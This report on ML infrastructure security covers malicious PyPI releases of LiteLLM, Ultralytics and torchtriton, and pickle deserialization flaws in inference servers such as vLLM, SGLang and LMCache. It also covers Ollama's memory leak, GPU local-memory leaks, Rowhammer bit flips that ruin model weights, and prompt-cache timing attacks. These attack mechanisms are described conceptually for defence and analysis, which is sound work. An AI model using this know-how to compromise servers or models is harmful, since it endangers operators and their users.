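LiteLLM said on the day that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls were not very independent, because the owner's token could switch off one and helped the attacker obtain the accounts needed to pass another. The attack might have failed if LiteLLM had still required the office laptop, but someone with an owner's powers might also have been able to change that rule.

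The new version contained two startup files. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that one loaded a program that stole credentials, including the keys to AI services stored in LiteLLM's database. The other started a background program that repeated the theft every hour and ran any code the attacker supplied. The malicious container images stayed available for 2 hours and 34 minutes, longer than the package on PyPI.

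The rebuild closed the route that the March attackers had used, because a malicious scanner in a separate environment could no longer find a permanent PyPI password. But it protected the release system mainly from outsiders and from the system's own tools, and much less from someone with an owner's token.

### Which defences would have worked

The table shows which common defences would have stopped each of the four attacks from reaching a user. The entries for pinning apply to a user who had pinned a safe version before the attack and did not upgrade during it.

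| Defence | torchtriton | Ultralytics | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Unreliable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pinned version with a hash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No | Last two versions only | Probably | No |
| Signed build record | No | Last two versions, if users required one | If users required one | If users checked the source |
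| Three-day wait before upgrading | Only partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on adding files to old releases | No | No | No | No |

Pinning means telling the installer to fetch one exact version of a package. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, so its users did not get the malicious package in March. Pinning could not protect people who downloaded the newest container image in October, because the malware was already inside it.

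Pinning a version number is unreliable on its own against dependency confusion, because anyone who registers a package's name can choose the same version numbers as the real package. Attackers can also redirect existing version labels. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that in March, TeamPCP redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on a Trivy tool for GitHub to malicious code. A build system that requested an older version by one of those labels would still have received the malware.

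A cryptographic hash solves both problems, because the installer rejects any file that differs from the one the user recorded. PyPI recommends storing hashes in a lock file and points out that pip's "freeze" command records only names and versions. But hashes do not show whether the original file was safe. Someone who created a lock file during an attack would have recorded the malware's hash. Hashes also suit PyTorch's nightly builds poorly, since most people install those builds to get the latest code.

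Publishers can protect themselves with short-lived credentials. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a project's build system proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that soon expires, so the project has no permanent password to steal. This would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, though a malicious scanner in the same environment as the publishing step might have been able to request its own token. Trusted Publishers did not stop the October attack because PyPI gave the token to LiteLLM's real release system. It also did not stop the first two malicious Ultralytics versions, which came from the project's own build system.

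Attackers have begun to adapt to short-lived credentials. On November 17, 2026, two malicious versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package appeared on PyPI, again with a startup file. The malware tried to steal existing tokens and obtain new ones from cloud services, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). It is unclear whether any service granted the requests. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing stored passwords is not enough. Paulsen recommends deleting the build environment after each job and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. Blocking connections would have limited the harm from all four attacks, but malware that sends data through DNS lookups, as torchtriton did, can get past a simple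 filter.

Signed build records show which system built a package and from what source code. The last two malicious Ultralytics versions had no such record because the attacker uploaded them with a token. Anyone who expected a record would have found its absence suspicious, but installers did not require one. In March, LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishers, so a missing record would not have seemed unusual.

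In October, the signature was valid, so checking it would have given users false confidence. But the build record for the container image named the repository with the extra hyphen as its source. A program that compared this name with the correct one could have rejected the image, though a person could easily have missed the difference.

Comparing a release with its public source code can also reveal tampering. Singh found a line in the October package that made the build tool include an extra folder, and neither the line nor the folder appeared in LiteLLM's public code. An automatic check would have had to ignore some harmless differences, because the release also contained four small changes found in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, and its version label on GitHub pointed to slightly different code. Reproducible builds would make such a check much more useful.

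LiteLLM changed its signing method in November so that it no longer depends on a stored key, which removes one more secret that someone could steal. But a hijacked release system could probably still get a valid signature, so the change alone would not prevent a repeat of the October incident.

Waiting before installing new releases would have been the easiest protection for most users. PyPI gives three days as an example, and an installer can apply the delay automatically to every new release. PyPI removed the malicious Ultralytics and LiteLLM versions well within that time. The torchtriton package stayed up for about five days, so a three-day wait might not have protected someone who installed a nightly build near the end of that period.

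Waiting also delays urgent repairs, such as the fixes for vLLM's critical flaws. PyPI therefore recommends scanning for known vulnerabilities as well, and some update tools exempt security fixes from the delay by default. A more basic objection is that if everyone waits, nobody will discover the malware. This was a serious concern in March, when a user discovered the attack because their computer froze, but it is less serious now that security companies examine new releases themselves. Singh published an analysis on the day of the October attack, and three companies caught the malicious versions of Microsoft's package. Security companies may pay less attention to obscure packages, so a short wait offers less protection for those.

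In July 2026, PyPI introduced a limit on adding files to old releases. A release can contain separate files for different operating systems and Python versions, so without a limit, someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for years. Pinning that version would not protect users, but checking the file's hash would. The limit is the least relevant defence to these cases because all four attackers published a new version or a new package.

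Users who can choose only one measure should use lock files with hashes, and those who upgrade often should also wait before installing new releases. Publishers still need short-lived credentials and separate build environments, because users who pin versions must eventually upgrade.

### Credentials that survived the clean-up

None of these defences fixes a mistake made in most of the attacks, which is removing a known problem but leaving the attacker a working credential. Ultralytics had an old token, Aqua replaced its credentials gradually, and LiteLLM did not cancel its master key. In November, someone uploaded the second malicious version of Microsoft's package after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the attacker still had permission to publish.

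Cancelling all credentials at once is disruptive, particularly for a company without a complete list of its keys. But replacing them gradually can fail if the attacker is watching, as Aqua's experience suggests. LiteLLM said after October that it was revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services. Even that may not be enough for victims of the attack on Microsoft's package. The security company StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets does not cancel tokens that a cloud service has already issued, so those victims also need to review the permissions behind the tokens.

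### Downloads and victims

Download counts are only a rough measure of how many people these attacks harmed. An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a single download may end up in a container that runs on thousands of machines.

Press reports at the time said torchtriton had been downloaded more than 2,300 times. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions in March. Soon after the LiteLLM attack, TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* mentioned claims of up to 500,000 victims, but did not say where the figure came from. That figure is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count unless each download reached several machines.

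PyPI also used its download count to estimate how many users had not pinned LiteLLM to a specific version. The malicious versions received about 780 downloads a minute, compared with a usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions, so about 40% to 50% of installations were probably taking the newest version automatically.

In October, the security company Wiz put the downloads of version 1.107.0 at about 49,000, or roughly 485 a minute. LiteLLM's usual rate by then was about 23 million a week, or 2,280 a minute, so about 21% of installations fetched the malicious version. More users may have pinned their versions after March. But the two download counts may come from different kinds of data, and the attacks happened at different times of day, so this is weak evidence that they did.

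TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimated about 150 downloads of Microsoft's package, based on the usual rate of 287 an hour. The two versions were available for 31 minutes and about eight minutes, so the same method gives closer to 190 for both. PyPI's much faster response limited the damage.

The best evidence of victims comes from the stolen data. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations. Corgea (2026) cautions that these findings do not prove that every named organisation had installed LiteLLM, or that attackers successfully used every stolen credential. A configuration file could mention Salesforce,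 for example, only because its owner was a Salesforce customer.

About four and a half hours after the October release, attackers were testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. There appears to be no public count, for either LiteLLM attack, of the organisations where such attempts succeeded.

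## 2024 onward: flaws in the servers that run models

A genuine release of an inference server can also let attackers run code through the channels its parts use to exchange data. The server divides its work among these parts. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, too much for a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so the server spreads it over several GPUs or machines. One process receives and schedules requests, while worker processes do the arithmetic.

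As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token, which it needs again for every later token. The server also stores these numbers in a cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. If a thousand requests begin with the same ten-page manual, the model may have to read the manual only once. LMCache, an open-source program that manages this cache for servers such as vLLM, can share it between machines.

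All of this requires constant messaging, which many servers handle with ZeroMQ, a general messaging library. ZeroMQ delivers bytes, and the receiving program has to rebuild objects from them. The Python version of ZeroMQ includes a function that does this with pickle, which can run code contained in the message as it rebuilds the objects. This is harmless if every message comes from the server's own processes, but if the channel accepts connections from other machines without a login, anyone who can reach it can send a message that runs a program on the server.

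### The same mistake in six projects

Oligo found this combination in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo then searched other inference servers and found nearly identical code in several. It published the results in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE | State in November 2025 |
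|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Pickle replaced with JSON, a plain text format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | New default engine without the flaw |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Check on who sent each message |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Pickle replaced with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete repairs |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | No repair |

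These repairs differ in strength. JSON holds only plain values, so a message in that format contains nothing to run. NVIDIA instead added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver computes the code again and rejects the message if the two differ. This blocks anyone without the key, but an attacker who takes over one worker would probably get it and could then attack the other workers. vLLM's developers moved users to a newer engine, so anyone who switched back to the old one presumably lost the protection.

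Oligo Security blames the flaw's spread on copied code. The evidence is good for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo says that Max Server borrowed from both. But its report shows no such link between Meta's code and vLLM's or NVIDIA's. Their developers may have independently used the same convenient function, and Oligo points out that the function's documentation contains little about the danger. A search for copied files could therefore miss some of the remaining cases, as with the unsafe model loaders that Dong and colleagues studied.

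Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. ZeroMQ has many uses outside machine learning, and Oligo identified only some of the connections as inference servers, so the number of servers that attackers could have taken over this way is unknown. Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no victims.

### The pattern after the warning

The mistake persisted despite the publicity. In April 2026, CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* described it in KTransformers, a program for speeding up language models. Its scheduler accepted pickle messages from any network without requiring a login.

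Orca Security found two more flaws in SGLang, one in its multimodal features and one in its features for dividing requests between machines. Each let outsiders run code on any SGLang server where they could reach the affected feature. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded another flaw in SGLang's backup system for models spread over several GPUs. Because each flaw was in a different feature, fixing one did not fix the others.

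LMDeploy, another program for serving language models, used pickle to rebuild the object in a message before checking that it was of the expected type, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. Any code in the message therefore ran before the check. The flaw affected versions from 0.9.2 until the fix in 0.16.0.

An attacker could exploit LMDeploy without access to its internal channel. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that a caller could use the server's ordinary web interface to set the address from which the server received the channel's messages. The server would then connect to the attacker's machine and read whatever arrived. The web interface required no login unless the operator had set a key.

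vLLM had the same weakness in features for sharing cached results. Vulners' *CVE-2025-29783* describes one that appeared when operators used Mooncake, a system for distributing the cache over several machines. In another case, operators could be exposed even if they had followed the instructions. vLLM let them give a private address for the channel, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that the PyTorch code underneath used this address only for outgoing connections and listened on every network interface anyway. PyTorch's developers received a private report and decided that the behaviour was intentional, in line with their policy on unprotected network links. vLLM's developers therefore added a workaround that forced the channel onto the private address.

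### LMCache's exception for pickle

LMCache already used MessagePack, the format that Modular adopted as its fix. This did not protect the server, because LMCache's developers had made an exception for one type of data, which the server unpacked with pickle. It did so while reading the message, before checking what kind of message it was.

JFrog published the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on October 7, 2026, with a severity score of 9.8 and no fix available. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), it affected every version of LMCache since 0.3.9, which was released in October 2025. The vulnerable code was therefore already public when Oligo issued its warning, and it stayed in use for almost a year after that.

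By default, only programs on the same machine could connect to the vulnerable channel. But sharing a cache between machines requires opening that channel, and LMCache's own Kubernetes example made it listen on every network interface. As with Ray, users were likely to copy a setup that was more open than the default. In the official containers, LMCache also ran as root, the account with full privileges.

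The fix came nine days later. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a summary of the security advisory, says that version 0.5.6 accepts only a fixed list of data types and no longer uses pickle for these messages. The example deployments now listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. Because the new version also changes the message format, operators will probably have to upgrade all the machines in a cluster at the same time.

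Operators who had kept that channel closed could still have left another open. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws that became public on October 7. LMCache's management server needed no login and, in versions up to 0.5.5, listened on every network interface by default. A caller could use it to read credentials from the program's settings or delete cached data. A separate interface ran scripts that callers sent, and an attacker could bypass the filter meant to restrict them. The Hacker News reports that test versions of 0.5.6 had already limited the management server to the local machine.

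The severity scores don't reflect these differences in default settings. The flaws in KTransformers and LMCache both scored 9.8, but KTransformers' channel was open to the network by default, whereas JFrog scored LMCache's flaw on the assumption that the operator had opened the channel. Someone deciding which server to repair first would have to check the settings as well as the score.

### How Ollama leaked its memory

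A server can also leak secrets without running any of the attacker's code. Ollama can convert an uploaded model from one number format to another, usually to make it smaller. A GGUF file records the shape of each array, and Ollama multiplied the dimensions to work out how many numbers to convert, but did not check the result against the amount of data in the file.

If a file declares 1,000,000 bytes of numbers but holds only 1,000, Ollama converts the 1,000 real bytes and then the next 999,000 bytes of its own memory, as if they were weights, and saves everything in the new model file. Ollama would also upload a model to an outside server for any caller, without a login, so the attacker could collect the file and recover the original data from memory.

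Ollama's developers wrote it mainly in Go, which, like Python, normally stops a program from reading beyond an array. However, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, found that the conversion code used a Go package called "unsafe", which bypasses this protection. Cyera discovered the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, which has a score of 9.1.

In Cyera's demonstration, three people shared an Ollama server, and the leaked memory contained users' prompts, the standing instructions given to other models, and environment variables, which are settings that often include API keys. If a programmer connects a coding assistant to Ollama, the output of the assistant's tools passes through the same memory. An attacker can't choose what lies next to the array, so a single attempt might yield little, but they could try again.

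Ollama fixed the flaw with a single check, which, according to Cyera, compares the declared number of elements with the actual size of the data before converting anything. The Safetensors reader makes much the same check. Ollama's earlier lack of one shows that even a format without executable instructions needs a reader that validates the data.

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, which is plausible given the survey of exposed services that Hammouchi and Lenzini cite. The number of vulnerable servers must have been lower, because a fix had been available for more than two months and some operators would have installed it.

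Cyera also says that Ollama listens on every network interface by default. This conflicts with Hammouchi and Lenzini's account and with The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), which says the Windows version listens only on the user's own machine. Cyera may have meant Ollama running in containers, where listening on every interface is usual. Either way, hundreds of thousands of owners had made their servers public.

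### A fix without a warning

Ollama's developers released the fix in version 0.17.1 on February 25, 2026, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). The CVE was not published until May. Cyera's timeline shows that the developers asked the researcher who found the flaw to obtain a CVE independently. The researcher applied on March 2 to MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, and was still waiting eight weeks later. The researcher then approached Echo, another organisation authorised to assign CVEs, which assigned one within two days. Cyera dates the publication to May 1, while the official record, reproduced by GCVE (2026), gives May 4.

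For about nine weeks, users had a fix but no public sign that they needed it urgently. Vulnerability scanners commonly compare installed versions with lists of CVEs, so they would not have flagged the flaw. Attackers could study the changed code and work out what it fixed. The researcher had warned Ollama's developers about this the day after the release and suggested publishing an advisory on GitHub, which would have been faster.

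There appear to be no public figures on how quickly users upgraded, so how much the delay slowed patching is unknown. Users who install every new version would have had the fix in February anyway. The delay mainly harmed organisations, often larger ones, that wait for a security notice before they change a working server.

Automatic updates would have helped, but Ollama's Windows updater had two flaws of its own, according to The Hacker News. It did not check an update's digital signature before installing it, and it let a malicious update put a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login. Exploiting either flaw was much harder than exploiting the memory leak, because an attacker had to control the update server or redirect Ollama to another one. Neither flaw had been fixed in May, and users were advised to turn off automatic updates, which would also have delayed fixes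 like the one in February.

### llama.cpp's network component

A network channel that avoids pickle is still unsafe if the code behind it mishandles memory. llama.cpp has an optional component that spreads a model over several machines. The component exchanges arrays in its own format and is written in C++, so the danger is memory corruption of the kind Xiao and colleagues found in OpenCV.

CVE-2026-137567 came from a missing check on empty arrays. When a client tells the component to copy one array over another, the component should check that the destination lies within the memory reserved for it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the component skipped this check when the destination had zero elements. The copy could then overwrite other parts of memory, which could crash the server or let the attacker run code. The component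 also reveals the addresses of its memory areas to anyone who asks, so address randomisation would have offered less protection than usual.

The developers released the fix, build b12658, on November 24, two days before the security company VulnCheck made the flaw public. Users could therefore install the fix as soon as they learned of the flaw. LMCache's users had to wait for a fix, while Ollama's had a fix available but had to wait to be told about the flaw.

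The same component had a similar flaw earlier that year. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp* describes how it skipped all its size checks if a message gave zero as an array's memory area. In both cases, a value that seemed to mean there was nothing to check turned off the protection. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the fix for the earlier flaw rejected the zero but left other fields in the message unchecked. Someone reported this on GitHub, but the report closed automatically after a period of inactivity. The problem received its own CVE in August.

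### Flaws that attackers have used

There is no public evidence that anyone has attacked real servers through the Ollama, LMCache or llama.cpp flaws. *Ollama < 0.17.1*, an entry from the testing company Pentest-Tools, notes that CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities does not include Ollama's memory leak. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) says the same about llama.cpp's flaw and reports no public exploit code for it.

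This is weak reassurance, because the llama.cpp flaw had been public for little more than a week by early December, and JFrog's advisory on LMCache gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked them. An attacker who reads memory also doesn't need to leave malware behind.

Attackers have used other flaws in closely related software. They began exploiting one in LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626, less than 13 hours after its disclosure, according to Vulners' *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626 Flaw Exploited Within 13 Hours of Disclosure*. Its severity score was 7.5, lower than those of most of the flaws with no known attacks, so a high score evidently does not predict which flaws attackers will choose.

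In June 2026, CISA confirmed attacks through a flaw in LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that two functions for testing a connection to an outside tool accepted a command from the caller and ran it on the server. They required a valid key but did not check whether its owner was an administrator, so the least privileged user could take over the server. Researchers at Horizon3.ai found that an attacker could do this without a key by also exploiting a flaw in Starlette, the web library that LiteLLM relied on. Version 1.83.7 restricted the two functions to administrators and updated Starlette. CISA published no details of the attacks, so it is unclear whether the attackers had keys.

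### Patching or isolation

Isolating these servers would probably have protected more of them than patching. An attack on a ZeroMQ channel or on llama.cpp's network component normally requires a connection to it, and only the server's own machines need one. A firewall works even against undiscovered flaws. LMCache's users had no patch during the year when the flaw was unknown or the nine days after its disclosure, but those who kept the channel on one machine were safe from outsiders throughout. Isolation would also have protected the exposed Ollama servers during the nine weeks when their owners had no reason to patch urgently. Few organisations could install a patch within the 13 hours that LMDeploy's attackers needed.

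The first patch for a flaw is often incomplete. SGLang and llama.cpp both needed further patches for closely related mistakes. Replacing pickle everywhere is a more lasting fix than securing one channel at a time, provided nobody adds an exception like LMCache's.

An inference server has to accept requests from its users. LiteLLM's flaw was in the interface that those users needed, so a company firewall would not have stopped an employee with an ordinary key from exploiting it. Attackers could likewise exploit vLLM's flaws in decoding images and video through ordinary requests. Only a patch removes these flaws, although an operator can disable individual functions that users do not need.

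Network isolation also does not protect a server from compromised machines on the same network. JFrog warned that a firewall lowers the risk from LMCache's flaw without removing it, since any machine that can still connect can run code. The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, where it could have reached internal channels closed to outsiders. An HMAC like NVIDIA's would help in that case, unless the infected machine held the key.

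A firewall that blocks only incoming connections can also fail. LMDeploy connected to an address the caller chose, and Ollama sent its leaked memory to an outside server. Most inference servers have little need to contact unknown addresses once they have downloaded a model, so operators could block outgoing connections as well with little disruption. This would have stopped both attacks from the internet.

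## 2024 onward: GPU memory and caches shared between users

A firewall does not stop an attacker who is already a legitimate user of the same machine. GPUs are expensive, so some organisations let several people's jobs take turns on one, and commercial model services use the same servers to answer thousands of customers. Since 2024, researchers have shown that one user of such a system can read another's chatbot replies, ruin their model or find out what they have asked.

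### Why GPUs separate users poorly

On an ordinary processor, the operating system gives each program its own memory and normally clears that memory before another program gets it. GPUs began as graphics hardware, where speed mattered most and a leak seldom had serious consequences. *LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, 2024) points out that GPU makers changed their designs quickly and documented them little. Trail of Bits knew of no common standard for how a GPU must handle sensitive data, and no general test for simple leaks. WebGPU, which lets web pages use the GPU, does clear memory and check each access to it, but these checks slow programs considerably.

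An attacker usually needs permission to run their own program on a GPU to attack another user's data there. On a shared server, an ordinary account is enough. On a laptop or phone, the attacker could hide the program in an app.

### Reading another program's leftovers

A GPU consists of many compute units, each with a small, fast store called local memory for numbers that a program needs repeatedly. On the GPUs affected by LeftoverLocals, nothing cleared this memory when a program finished, so the next program could read what was left. The code to read it can be shorter than ten lines. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB in total. A model with seven billion weights has roughly 33 layers, so an attacker who reads the memory after every layer collects about 181 MB per query.

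Trail of Bits used these leftovers to follow a conversation with a model running in llama.cpp. The leftovers included about 80 MB of weights, enough to recognise a public model, which the attacker could then download. The model's last layer multiplies a large table of weights by a short list of numbers computed from the conversation so far. The table, at about 128 MB, was too big to steal, but the downloaded model included a copy. The list took up only about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory, so the attacker could steal it, do the same multiplication and get the same next token as the victim. The stolen text had some missing, repeated or wrong words but was easy to follow.

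For the demonstration, Trail of Bits made the attack easier by replacing llama.cpp's code for this multiplication with a version that kept the whole list in local memory. It says that a more complex calculation would work against the original code. The method also requires the model's weights, so it would not reconstruct replies from a private model, though the leftovers could still expose other data. The attack worked between containers without a container escape because the containers shared a GPU.

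Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it in some Imagination GPUs. The table shows the state of fixes in January 2024 and the later remedy from AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*.

| Maker | Repair |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 processors and at least one older iPad, but still present in an M2 MacBook Air |
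| AMD | A new operating mode that stops programs running in parallel and clears registers between them, on supported products |
| Qualcomm | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Fixed in a software release of December 2023 |

NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and tests on an Intel GPU found no leak. Researchers had already exposed similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs, which may explain why NVIDIA had dealt with the problem.

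Clearing the memory is a simple fix in principle, but the GPU has to do it before anyone else can use that memory. One open-source driver for AMD's GPUs cleared it with a separate job, so an attacker's program could run before that job did. Users could clear the memory in their own GPU code, but much of that code is deep inside libraries, and a compiler may delete the clearing step because the program never reads the cleared memory again.

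Trail of Bits thought most large clouds were probably safe because they rarely let customers share a GPU in this way, but could not confirm this. It did observe the leak on Linux servers with several users.

### How one flipped bit can ruin a model

An attacker can also change data in GPU memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The chip regularly restores every charge, but if a program accesses one row often enough before the next restoration, a bit in a nearby row can flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

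Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in the 48 GB memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, by repeatedly accessing the same rows. A flip took at least 12,300 accesses to one row between refreshes. The memory has a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank, or section. The researchers overwhelmed it by accessing up to 24 rows in turn. They found eight bits they could flip in the four banks they tested.

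Whether a flip matters depends on its position in the number. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. The value is

±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, f is 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. This one weight can then outweigh all the others in the same sum. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005. The first exponent bit is 0 for every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a typical model, so an attacker has many targets.

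Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers running in PyTorch. The table shows the results for one of the bits that landed in this position.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.12% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.10% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. These results are the worst from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but an attacker would need fewer. With another bit in the same position, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average after eight attempts. Two bits that landed in the fraction had almost no effect. ResNet50, for instance, still scored 80.24%.

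The attack works only if the attacker's data and the victim's are in the same memory bank and error correction is off. The researchers also relied on a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. They freed the block containing the weak bit just before the victim's model loaded, so that the model's weights filled it. They found no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

An owner would soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong, so this is mainly a method of sabotage. But earlier research on ordinary processors used bit flips to plant backdoors in models, which are much harder to notice. Checking the model file would not reveal either change, because only the copy in the GPU's memory has changed.

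### When error correction fails

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit in each small block. On the A6000, turning ECC on slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and used about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA advised customers to enable it, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The advice was good while flips were rare, because two seldom fell in the same block.

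A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, made bit flips far more common. Earlier attacks had accessed the decoy rows that distract the memory's defence as often as the rows next to the target, but the new attack concentrates on the rows next to the target. The researchers had to stop the GPU from merging repeated accesses to a row, so they spread the accesses over separate groups of threads. They also found that the defence acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which allowed longer attacks between its interventions.

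On the A6000, this produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte, about 7,200 times as many as GPUHammer's 16. The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times compares the older A6000 result with the new result on the A5000, a more vulnerable card.

At that rate, several flips sometimes fall in one block. ECC detects two flips but cannot repair them. Three flips can look like a single error in a different place, so the attempted repair leaves wrong data without warning. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it.

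Bit flips can also give an attacker control of the whole computer. A GPU keeps page tables, which record the memory that each program may use, and a flip in one can give a program access to memory that should be off limits. *GPUBreach* (2026) used this to take over the host computer even when it had an IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. Lin and colleagues then took over a host through an A6000 with ECC on. They searched for suitable bits for four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. It could use two-bit errors because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, but this method worked only with the IOMMU off. With it on, the researchers needed a silent three-bit error, and they found only one.

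Lin and colleagues caused bit flips on four workstation cards of the same generation, but they tested error correction (ECC) only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the others did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly says that the takeover works on all four with ECC enabled. The attack caused no flips on the newer L4, L40 and RTX 4090, though Lin and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated access patterns might.

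NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU and watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover, but "limit" is more accurate because both GPUBreach and the three-bit error got past an IOMMU.

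### What a fast answer reveals

An attacker can exploit some leaks between users with only an ordinary account on a model service. A prompt cache, such as the one LMCache manages, makes the first token of a reply arrive sooner when the prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. If all customers share the cache, a fast response to a guessed prompt suggests that someone else has recently sent it. Unlike an eavesdropper on streamed replies, the attacker does not have to intercept traffic.

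In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the response. For comparison, they timed new prompts, which could not be in the cache, and collected 250 timings of each kind.

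Network delays vary, so no single timing proves anything. Gu and colleagues therefore compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of responses that arrive within t seconds. The test finds the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max over t of [F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)]

If 70% of responses to repeated prompts arrive within 0.4 seconds but only 20% of responses to new ones do, the gap at that point is 0.5. The test calculates how likely a gap that large would be if the service had no cache. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if that probability was below one in 100 million. With 250 timings of each kind, the gap must be at least roughly 0.3 to meet that threshold.

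The audit detected caching at eight services. Seven shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching, but not the chat models tested. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as the companies had documented. The audit could miss a cache that saved little time. DeepSeek disclosed that it used a cache, but the audit did not detect it from response times.

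This leak is real but narrow, because an attacker has to guess the text exactly from the beginning, and short matches save too little time to measure. Gu and colleagues tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time and failed because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each guess also enters the cache, so an attacker who repeats a guess may only detect their own earlier request. Standard forms are more exposed. If a long form begins with a client's name and the rest is public, an attacker could try a list of names, and only the right one would also match the long text that follows.

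After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five services made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Giving each user a separate cache completely removes the leak between users. It should also keep much of the speed gained from caching, since strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Schuster and colleagues traced this kind of leak to systems that adapt to all their users, which separate caches prevent.

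### Confidential computing

These repairs protect users from each other, but whoever runs the server can normally still read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The processor encrypts a customer's data before sending it to main memory and keeps even the machine's administrator from seeing it unencrypted. It also provides attestation, a signed report of the software running on the machine. The customer can check the signature, which depends on a key certified by the manufacturer, before sending a model or private records.

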